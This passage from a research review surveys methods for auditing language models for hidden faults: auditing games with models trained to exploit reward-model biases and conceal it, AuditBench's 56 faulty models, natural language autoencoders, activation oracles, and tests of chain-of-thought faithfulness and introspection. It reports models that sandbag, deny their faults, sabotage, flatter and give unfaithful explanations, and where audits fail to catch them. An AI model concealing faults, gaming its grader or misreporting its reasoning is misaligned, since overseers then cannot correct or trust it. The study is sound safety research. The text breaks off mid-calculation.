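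Directions may not carry over from one model to another either. Separately trained misaligned models often have nearly the same misalignment direction, but *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports an exception. Removing the direction found in a model trained on bad medical advice made that model less misaligned, but removing the same direction from a version of the same base model trained on insecure code made it *more* misaligned. A developer who reuses a published direction without testing it could make the fault worse.

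How a direction is used also matters. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt on a smaller model in which steering *away* from the persona during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They attribute the increase to the training compensating for the steering. Each condition was run only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result is the opposite of what one would expect if subtracting a bad trait made a model better.

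Nadaf's experiments were more successful at checking repairs than at making them. To find out whether one of the weight edits had removed the fault or only hidden it, he injected the persona directions into the edited model in increasing doses. If the edit had removed the tendency, a larger dose should have been needed to bring the misalignment back. It came back at the same dose as before, 0.15, and about 97% of the persona structure he extracted from the edited model lay in the part he had supposedly cleared. A prompt that invited the bad behaviour also brought it back, so a developer without internal access could have discovered the failure, but only by thinking of a suitable prompt.

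## Experiments on finding planted faults with and without access to internals

It is hard to think of a prompt that will reveal a fault nobody has described. Researchers measure this difficulty with auditing games. They give investigators a model with a planted fault, without telling them what the fault is, and count how often the investigators find it. The investigators may be people or AI agents, and the organisers let each one use conversations with the model, its activations, its training data, or some mixture of these.

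In some games the investigator only has to say what the model does wrong, while in others they also have to say why. Internal access has so far helped more with explaining the fault than with identifying it.

### A model that plays to its grader

Reinforcement learning often uses a second model, called a reward model, to grade the answers of the model being trained. The reward model has learned to predict which answers people prefer, but its predictions have quirks that the model being trained can learn to exploit. In 2025, Marks and colleagues built an auditing game around a model they had deliberately trained to exploit such quirks.

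Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later used a version of the game based on Claude Haiku 3.5, describe two stages of training. In the first, the model read ordinary text mixed with invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly shared. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. In the second stage, fine-tuning on examples and rewards taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. An investigator could easily notice the liking for chocolate, but to win they had to work out the motive that connected dozens of these preferences.

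*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of tools for this kind of work, reports that three of the four human teams found the planted motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that this success relied crucially on access to the training data. The fake documents were in that data, so anyone who found them could read the motive in plain English. The result is therefore much less useful for deciding whether investigators need a model's internals, because a team with both the activations and the documents can't show that it needed the activations. Four teams are also a tiny sample, and people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

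Investigators without access to internals did worse in a second game from 2025, which concerned sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on tests of its abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues cite the game as a case where black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

### Agents in place of people

An AI agent starts every game without knowing the answer, so researchers can run it many times and change one tool at a time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an investigator agent that chats with the model, searches its training data by meaning, and uses interpretability tools. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. Its main weakness was fixating on early ideas. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

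If each run has an independent 13% chance of success, pooling ten runs will give at least one success about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87^10), but someone still has to recognise which of the ten reports is right.

Bricken and colleagues found that both interpretability tools and data search were key to winning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the faulty model, including the fake documents, but failed with an SAE trained on text without those documents. An SAE mostly learns features for concepts that are common in its training text, so the successful one may have worked as an indirect way of searching the documents. If so, the result is weaker support for examining internals, because an auditor who needs the incriminating text to build the tool could search that text directly.

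Bricken and colleagues also used this game to develop their agent, so its score may overstate its ability. They warn that agents sometimes fail where a person wouldn't, for instance by losing track of a long investigation, so a tool that is useless to an agent might still help people.

### Asking questions about an activation

Someone still has to interpret SAE features. Another approach is to train a language model to answer questions about activations in ordinary language. *LatentQA* introduced this task and a way to generate training examples, each pairing an activation with a question and an answer. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on a wider mix of tasks, including predicting the text around an activation. In their opening example, a model was fine-tuned to play Taboo, where it had to lead the user to the word "tree" without using it.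 When the researchers gave the oracle this model's activations, its answers included both the goal of the game and the secret word.

A correct answer from an activation oracle doesn't prove that the oracle has read anything hidden. An activation carries a lot of information about the text that produced it, so the oracle could reconstruct that text and answer as any reader of the conversation could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this text inversion and says it makes oracles hard to evaluate. The paper proposes training on better conversational data and feeding the oracle activations from several layers and positions at once, but predicts that the largest gains will come from a better unsupervised training task.

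The question can also mislead. For example, an investigator who asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian has already supplied a plausible answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question raised or lowered scores by up to 10%. The oracles also gave confident false answers.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids the leading question because nobody asks it anything. Both of its models start as copies of the target, the model under investigation. The verbaliser receives one activation, h, in the place where a word would normally go in its prompt, and writes a short description, z. The reconstructor keeps only the target's layers up to the one that h came from. It receives the description and nothing else, and has to produce the original list of numbers. Training tries to minimise the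 average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

AR(z) is the reconstructor's output, and E means the average over many activations and descriptions. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1. Suppose h = (0.6, 0.8), and the reconstructor outputs (0.8, 0.6) from one description and (1, 0) from another. The errors are 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 and 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.80. Reinforcement learning then makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions like the first, while ordinary training moves the reconstructor's outputs closer to h.

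The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing that average every time, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives an error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

The loss does not require the verbaliser to write readable English. If training starts from plain copies of the target model, the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never processed an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm-up. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes down what a language model would probably need to track at that point, and they train the two halves of the NLA on these summaries. The warm-up usually gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and later training raises it to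 0.6–0.8. In early experiments without a warm-up, some runs degenerated into garbled text even while the FVE was rising.

The two models might still develop a private code that only looks like English. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on what the descriptions mean.

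The reconstructor can also turn an edited description into a steering vector. If z is the original text and z' the edited one, the steps are:

Δ = AR(z') − AR(z)

h' = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

The second line adds a vector in the direction of Δ that is α times as long as h. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a rhyming couplet about a hungry man who grabs a carrot. The NLA's description at the end of the couplet's first line mentioned "rabbit", which the model hadn't yet written. They changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, and at a high enough strength "rabbit" disappeared from the couplet's second line. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the steering worked only about half the time and some of the lines were odd.

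In another test, the system prompt included a statement that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed references to reward into references to penalty in the NLA's description, then steered the model with the difference between the two versions. This made odd answers much more likely. The result is more persuasive than the rhyme test because the edit didn't contain the answer it produced. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

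### An audit without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the reward-model game with a new auditor, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They trained the NLA and a new SAE on general text that contained none of the fake Oxford documents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor found the hidden motive in 12–15% of runs when it had an NLA and in less than 3% when it didn't, even if it had other interpretability tools.

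In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the answer, and read descriptions of the chocolate as an instance of known reward-model bias. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea connecting it to the model's other oddities. The SAE didn't reliably help the agent, with or without the training data. The NLA helped the agent connect the oddities to a cause, but it didn't noticeably increase the number of oddities the agent found.

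The auditing agents didn't need the NLA when they could search the right data. When they had only the pretraining text, which contained the fake documents, they often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once, and the NLA was nearly a distraction. They did worse when they had all the training data, because they assumed the fault came from the later fine-tuning and mostly searched there. The NLA did improve their results in that case.

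So in this game, reading activations was a substitute for reading the right documents. A developer can search its own training data, but an outside auditor often can't. Searching works best when a document describes the fault, though, and even a developer who suspects a particular batch of data can wrongly conclude that it is nearly harmless by testing it alone. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, fine-tuned an open model on examples of cheating that all carried the same special instruction. The model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, much like a model without this fine-tuning. When clean examples without the instruction made up 80% of the mixture, the rate under that instruction rose to 16%, while the rate under an ordinary prompt didn't change.

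The comparison between 12–15% and 3% is about as close as this literature comes to testing whether internals are needed to find a cause, but it has weaknesses. The researchers trained the NLA at a layer just before the middle of the model because earlier work had found the reward-model concept there. Output from NLAs at a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models, and an auditor who didn't already know the answer would have no reason to prefer the earlier layer. The definition of success may also favour the NLA. A report succeeded if it established that the model had information about its biases as a documented phenomenon, and the researchers had extended the grading rules to credit evidence of this from internals.

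Another uncertainty is that some of the NLA's descriptions may draw on knowledge in the verbaliser's weights instead of the activation it is given. The verbaliser starts as a copy of the faulty model, so its weights already reflect the fake Oxford paper. This hardly matters to an auditor who wants a lead to follow up, but it matters more to someone who wants to treat the description as a reading of what the target was computing at that moment.

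### False statements that rebuild the right numbers

NLA descriptions often contain plainly false claims. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, the Opus 4.6 NLA named a source the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about details, and that true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring words. They advise reading for repeated themes and confirming them by other methods. These rules of thumb are based on claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. Nobody knows whether they hold for claims about what the model was planning or suspected.

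The loss does little to prevent false descriptions, because they can be as useful to the reconstructor as true ones. If the verbaliser wrote "cat" whenever an activation represented a dog, the reconstructor could learn to produce dog activations from the word "cat". Paraphrasing the description as "feline" or translating it into French as "chat" wouldn't expose the mistake, since both words still mean cat.

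Other researchers tested how far this can go by training NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code, changing only the summaries that Claude wrote for the warm-up. When each summary ended with an irrelevant call for the destruction of Carthage, later training removed the call within 100 steps. But when the summaries were false but related to the text, the resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 after a normal warm-up, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible as descriptions of the text.

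The normal NLA was a weak baseline. Only 7.6% of its statements were plausible at the end of training, down from 21% after the warm-up, even though its reconstruction had improved. One likely reason is that both kinds of summary quoted the final word of the text correctly. An NLA trained only on the last paragraph of each summary, which describes that word, reached 0.67, so the content of the rest apparently matters little.

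The NLA for Opus 4.6 is much more accurate than the one for Qwen2.5-7B, which is a small and dated model. About 64% of the Opus NLA's claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details were plausible, although its FVE was only 0.61. Larger models may therefore produce more truthful descriptions, but the FVE can't be used to tell whether they do. An NLA's output still needs to be checked. It was useful in the reward-model game because the agent could then question the model about it.

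Computing requirements also limit the method. For Gemma 3 27B, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so auditors can't practically cover more than about ten thousand tokens of a conversation and have to choose which parts to examine.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Testing on a single planted motive can make one tool look better than it is, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 faulty models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, or praise reserved for researchers from Anthropic. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents that described it. They then trained each model not to admit to its behaviour, using either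 a weaker or a stronger method. Before this training, the models trained on documents confessed in reply to about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations to about 9%. The stronger method reduced both figures to 2% or less.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It won if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behaviour. It only had to identify *what* the model did, which is easier than finding the motive, as the reward-model game required.

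Three of the extra tools prompt the model in unusual ways. One has it continue plain text outside any conversation, another has it write the user's next message, and the third forces it to begin its answer with chosen words. In the "scaffolded" versions, a helper model writes many varied prompts for the tool and returns all the results to the agent. The table gives average success over all 56 models.

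| Tools given to the agent | Uses activations? | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Chat and scaffolded text continuation | No | 58.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded user messages | No | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded forced openings | No | 51.6% |
| Chat only | No | 35.5% |
| Chat and any one of those three tools without a helper | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The white-box tools were SAEs, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which translates activations into the tokens they make more likely. They helped most with models that had learned their fault from documents and received the weaker training against confession, raising average success from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. Steering towards honesty lowered that average, because models steered this way often admitted to faults they didn't have, which gave the agent false leads. It scored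 11 points below chat alone on these models, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. Scaffolded text continuation reached 86.6% on the same models. After the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse on average with the white-box tools than with chat alone.

Results on individual faults make it hard to call any tool indispensable. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. Chat alone exposed this in 1 run out of 16, SAEs in 8, activation oracles in 14, and two of the scaffolded black-box tools in 15 each. Anyone who compared only chat and activation oracles would have concluded that finding this fault required internal access. None of the white-box tools helped with the model that praised Anthropic researchers. Scaffolded user messages exposed that fault in 15 of 16 runs for one version of the model and 14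 of 16 for another. They worked because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then checked how it treated those users.

AuditBench is strong evidence that a good search without access to internals can beat the internal tools of early 2026, but it didn't test the two kinds of access on the same prompts. The SAEs, the logit lens and the oracles worked from activations on 50 generic prompts, whereas the helper model wrote varied prompts and could follow hints from the agent. A fault that appears only in special circumstances may leave little trace in the activations for a generic prompt. Running an oracle on the helper's prompts would separate the benefit of varied prompts from the benefit of internal access, but none of the thirteen conditions did this or included an NLA. AuditBench also casts doubt on the figure of less than 3% for auditors without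 NLAs in the reward-model game, since better black-box tools might raise it.

Some of the failures came from the agent rather than the tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text continuation, the agent never used it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The SAE revealed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles. In 2025, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues had compared internal and external ways of extracting models' secrets without using an agent. Such comparisons show whether a method uncovers the evidence. AuditBench also tests whether an investigator can use that evidence, and this result should change as agents improve.

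On the hardest models, those that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confession, success averaged 22.2% across the tools. No tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points. Neither black-box nor white-box tools helped much on these models, so the failure of the black-box tools is not evidence that white-box ones are needed.

### Reading a fault from the weights

Except for data search, the methods described so far require running the model on a prompt, which may not trigger the fault. Comparing a fine-tuned model's weights with those of the original model could avoid this problem, because the weights don't depend on the prompt.

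Shone and Dunlap published such comparisons, made neuron by neuron, in November 2026. They studied models with planted triggers, emergent misalignment, or a trait picked up through subliminal learning, in which one model learns another's preferences from seemingly unrelated data. They used the differences to find the neurons behind the trained behaviour, and built auditing methods that identify the behaviour from the weights. The neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

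This approach works only if people can interpret neurons, many of which respond to unrelated things. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) argues that it is better to look at what a neuron adds to the model's calculation than only at what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in response both to a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automatic description, based only on what made the neuron fire, didn't mention the name. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

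Neurons chosen this way steered models about as well as trained methods did, without labelled examples. As detectors of harmful text, they generally beat searches by keyword or similarity but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their advantage for auditing is that auditors don't need to know the fault in advance, as they would to collect labelled examples. But the method requires comparing the model with a version from before the fault. A developer who has just fine-tuned a model has one, but there may be no clean version if the fault arose gradually during the original training.

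### How planted faults differ from natural ones

Planted faults may be unusually easy to find with access to a model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model's activations, while a fault that arises during ordinary training may be more spread out. Planted faults are easier still to find when the model has learned them from documents that describe them. Scaffolded text continuation seems to have done so well partly because a model that has learned from documents can be led to write more of them. In the reward-model game, the whole motive existed as a written theory before the model acted on it. A model that learns to please its grader by trial and error may not have any such theory for an NLA to put into words.

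Other differences make planted faults harder to find than natural ones. The makers of these games trained their models to deny their own misbehaviour, which developers don't normally do. A model that hasn't been taught to hide a fault might reveal it when asked directly. It's unclear which of these differences matters more. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of faulty model because nobody knows which kind future models will resemble.

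The games also barely test for false alarms. Every AuditBench model has a planted fault, and the agent gets ten guesses. In a real audit there may be nothing to find, and nine wrong accusations would be a serious problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent correctly identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared two that weren't. But the saboteurs weren't trained in concealment, and two innocent models are very few. An auditor who wrongly accused half of all innocent models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

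Investigations of real faults often begin after somebody has seen the model misbehave, as when NLAs helped trace a Claude model's unexpected replies in Russian to badly prepared training data. The reward-model game is the closer match to these investigations, because the model's odd behaviour is easy to see and the task is to explain it. But developers of a real model can't rely on finding a document that explains why it misbehaves.

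## How accurately models explain their own behaviour

A developer who can't trace a behaviour to particular documents can still ask the model why it behaved that way. Asking takes very little effort, and the answer might include a cause that nobody had thought of. But the answer can guide a repair only if it is faithful, meaning that it gives the real causes.

Researchers can expose a confabulation by removing a factor that the explanation names, as with the English name in the question to Llama. They can find causes that an explanation leaves out by changing a factor in the input, then checking whether the model's behaviour changes and whether the explanation mentioned that factor. These tests show which parts of the input mattered but not what the model did with them, and a model can correctly identify those parts while misdescribing how it used them.

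### How a model adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Two groups of features work in parallel. One adds a number near 36 to a number near 60 and estimates a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Later features combine the two results to get 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. But they found the same parallel features as before and no sign of carrying. They think the model learned to add by whatever route predicted the right digits, and separately learned to explain addition from text in which people describe the method they were taught at school.

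This doesn't matter while the answers are right. But suppose the model began to answer 85. A developer who believed its account of carrying would conclude that it had forgotten the 1, since 3 + 5 = 8, and would write training examples about carrying. An estimate that was ten too low would also produce 85. Training on carrying might still help, because training adjusts weights wherever doing so reduces the loss, but the developer would have no reason to check sums without a carry, such as 32 + 51, where the estimate could be just as wrong.

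### Hints that change an answer

In the best-known test of written reasoning, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints into multiple-choice questions and checked whether the models' chains of thought mentioned them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 only 39%. Where reinforcement learning had made models exploit the hints more, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This is a bad sign for correction, because developers would want to know when a model is exploiting a flaw in its reward.

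Young repeated the test on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions and this procedure:

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers again with a hint pointing to a wrong option, for example a note that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. The hint counts as an influence only if the answer changed, and changed to the hinted option.
4. In those cases, a judge reads the reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

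The faithfulness rate is the share of influences that a model acknowledged. Across all models, it was 69.7% (7,161 of 10,276). ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest rate, at 39.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest, at 89.9%. Model size explained little of the variation; two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8%, almost double the earlier figure. Young gives three likely reasons: more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement. The choice of standard can have a very large effect on the score. The table compares Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts with those of a second system, which searches the reasoning for telltale phrases and sends only unclear cases to a panel of three models.

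| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second system |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data containing an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone broke into the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Both columns are based on the same reasoning about the professor. The phrase search counted any mention of the professor, while Sonnet judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. If a model mentions the professor but then argues for the answer as if it had worked it out alone, the two methods can give different results. So there is no single figure for how often models admit to being influenced, but by either method, they leave out some real causes.

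Models also leave some kinds of influence out of their explanations more often than others. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A developer who asked only about suspicious influences would overestimate the model's candour.

The final answers were much less informative than the reasoning. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought and 28.6% of their answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and none of its answers. Young reads this as systematic suppression, which seems too strong, since the prompt asked for an answer, not an account of what had influenced it. But the gap does mean that a developer should read the reasoning if it is available. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*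 (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mention such cues significantly more often than models that aren't.

### Explanations that help predict the next answer

As models improve, hints sway their answers less often, so hint tests give researchers fewer cases to study. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. They used a test based on this idea, which should keep working as models improve.

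They had 18 models make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain each one. A second model then saw the case and the answer, and predicted how the first model would judge another case that differed in at most two details. It made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

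gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 75% to 83%, it removes 8 of the 25 percentage points of error, a gain of 32%. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of between 11% and 36.5%, so they contained information about how the models decide.

Unrelated models could supply much of that information. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, and the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the family of models. The replacements therefore kept roughly 88–95% of the benefit. The researchers treat the remainder as evidence that models have some information about themselves that other models lack. This is reasonable because the difference appeared in every family, but a developer could get most of the benefit by asking a different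 model to guess at an explanation.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predicting models. For instance, GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma in which staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. Anyone relying on the explanation would have concluded that sex played no part in the choice.

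The gain also varied by subject, from 42.8% for predicting diabetes to 6% for moral dilemmas of this kind. The small gain on moral dilemmas matters for correction because unwanted behaviour often involves a moral choice. The same models' explanations weren't always evasive about sex and race, though. When the models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's education or occupation made misleading explanations more common, but changing their sex or race didn't. Mayne and colleagues think most of the failures occurred because the models had difficulty putting the main considerations into words.

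### Tendencies that a model can name

Developers usually want to correct a tendency rather than a single answer, and models can sometimes describe their own tendencies. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Betley and colleagues in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure", although nobody had trained it to describe itself. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) recounts that, in the same work, models fine-tuned to make risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a tiny add-on is enough to produce this ability, but that the ability is specific to the subject of the training.

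Models can also report precise details of how they make choices. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned models to choose using randomly generated weights for different considerations, and the models then reported those weights accurately. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the models may have stored facts about themselves during training without monitoring anything at the moment of choice. That distinction is important for a theory of introspection, but it matters much less to a developer, who can use a correct report either way.

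Nobody can count on a model to explain its own behaviour accurately. The AuditBench models that had learned a fault from example conversations rarely admitted it, even before the researchers trained them to hide it.

### Thoughts that researchers inject

A model could produce many of these explanations from its input alone, as an outsider could. To test whether its reports depend on its internal state, researchers have to change that state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with steering, in experiments that Anthropic first published in October 2025. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded the model's activations on a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words to get a vector for the concept. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its activations, and asked whether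 it noticed one and what it was about.

At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named an injected concept in about 20% of trials. Without an injection, the released Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 trials. By the rule of three, the false alarm rate could be as high as 3%, which is still far below 20%. The model often reported the injection before writing anything related to the concept, so in those cases it can't have inferred the injection from its own words.

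*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* sets four conditions for calling a model's report about its internal state introspective. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and the model must not have inferred it from reading earlier output. The model must also represent that it is in that state, instead of merely being more likely to say a related word. The experiments don't test this fourth condition directly.

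In a related experiment, Lindsey forced the model to answer an unrelated question with the word "bread", then asked whether it had meant to. The model usually apologised and said it was an accident. When Lindsey added the "bread" vector to the model's activations from before the answer, it more often claimed to have meant the word and invented a reason why bread had come to mind. The model drew on real internal evidence to judge whether it had meant the word, but it made up the reason, which is what a developer looking for a cause would want.

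Lederman and Mahowald repeated the injection test on two of the largest open models, using 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Llama 3.1 405B detected up to 31.7% of injections and Qwen3-235B up to 53.9%. Neither model named the concept correctly in more than 14% of trials at any layer. Qwen answered "apple" in 74.8% of its wrong guesses, whatever concept the researchers had injected. Supplying the right word in advance improved the models' guesses more than their detection. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models can detect that something is unusual but mostly can't identify it.

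The steered models also agreed with some odd suggestions. In one setting, Qwen claimed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It detected real injections more often than it made these claims in the same setting. A tendency to answer yes therefore probably explains part of the result, but it doesn't explain all of it.

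Singh and colleagues tested what the models were detecting by adding trials in which an unusual prompt, rather than a change to its activations, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models frequently reported these as injections, even after the researchers had explained the difference. This suggests that the models were detecting odd situations in general, not changes to their own activations. The researchers couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, so the criticism may not apply equally to them. Singh and colleagues also revisited experiments in which models had seemed to predict labels computed from their own activations, and found that simple classifiers given only the input predicted the labels just as well.

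Other work is more favourable. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces models' detection of steering to several directions and many feed-forward steps, and reports that a trained steering vector improved detection by about 75%. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites models explicitly trained to report steering, which detected new concepts with high accuracy and no false alarms on trials without steering.

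Even perfect detection of unusual activations would miss many faults, because some faults are part of a model's normal state, as when a flattering model flatters someone. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, only 2 of 50 trials suggested introspection.

### Training a model to explain itself

If models don't explain themselves well by default, developers can train them to. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. These results support the idea of privileged access, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines as a model's ability to reach information about its own computation that outsiders can't reliably recover from its behaviour. But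 that review also cites a finding that models predicted their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their answers are, no better than they predicted that of other models.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, went further and trained models to predict the results of experiments on them. In one task, the model under study answered a multiple-choice question that ended with a hint. The explaining model had to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, to what. In another task, the explaining model had to predict the effect of replacing an activation with one from a different sentence. The researchers ran the experiments first and used the results as training answers. The table gives the share of fully correct predictions about Qwen3-8B.

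| Explaining model | Removing a hint | Replacing an activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, not trained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Training made far more difference than using the same model did. Before training, Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6% of the hint cases, although the researchers had arranged for the answer to change in about half of them.

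Qwen may outperform Llama in the hint task because a copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by simply answering the question. Singh and colleagues similarly suggest that a model in *Looking Inward* might predict its behaviour by running through it. That counts as privileged access in a sense, but a developer wouldn't learn from it why the model gave that answer.

In a third task, models described what features of Llama 3.1 8B respond to. The trained Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100, the older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, and Qwen scored 70.3. So a closely related model can explain a model as well as the model can explain itself, and the Llama models' advantage over Qwen seems to come from having similar activations. Li and colleagues confirm that explanations improve as the explaining model's activations become more like those of the model being explained.

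Training a model to describe its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models learned to predict their own behaviour much better, but that the training also shifted it. Suppose a model learns to report that it gives in to users 30% of the time, which was correct before training, but the same training lowers the rate to 20%. The report is then wrong about the trained model. Researchers should therefore test the trained model's predictions against its new behaviour. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by training a copy to explain the unchanged original, so their method isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense.

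### An add-on that makes models describe their faults

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, applied the same idea to hidden faults. They fine-tuned about 600 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known peculiarity, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained one small add-on to make any of these versions describe its own peculiarity when asked. An auditor can attach the add-on to another version of Llama whose fault is unknown.

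On AuditBench, the investigating agent succeeded 59% of the time with the add-on, 53% with the next-best tool in the comparison, and 44% with the best earlier white-box tool. Shenoy and colleagues call the 59% the best result so far, but the AuditBench researchers had recorded 58% for scaffolded text continuation, a black-box tool, so the real lead may be tiny. Without an agent, the add-on produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models, even though all of them had been trained not to confess.

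In the reward-model game, a Llama version of the model was asked 100 general questions. Its answers disclosed 2 of its 52 biases without the add-on and 16 with it. They never included the motive behind the biases, which was to please the reward model. In the Claude version of the game, an auditor equipped with an NLA sometimes found that motive.

False alarms are a problem too. The add-on led two models that deliberately did badly on tests to claim some such behaviour in 33% of their answers, but it led comparable models that had other faults to make the same claim in 15.8%. Suppose 1 model in 10 does this. The share of such claims that come from a guilty model is then:

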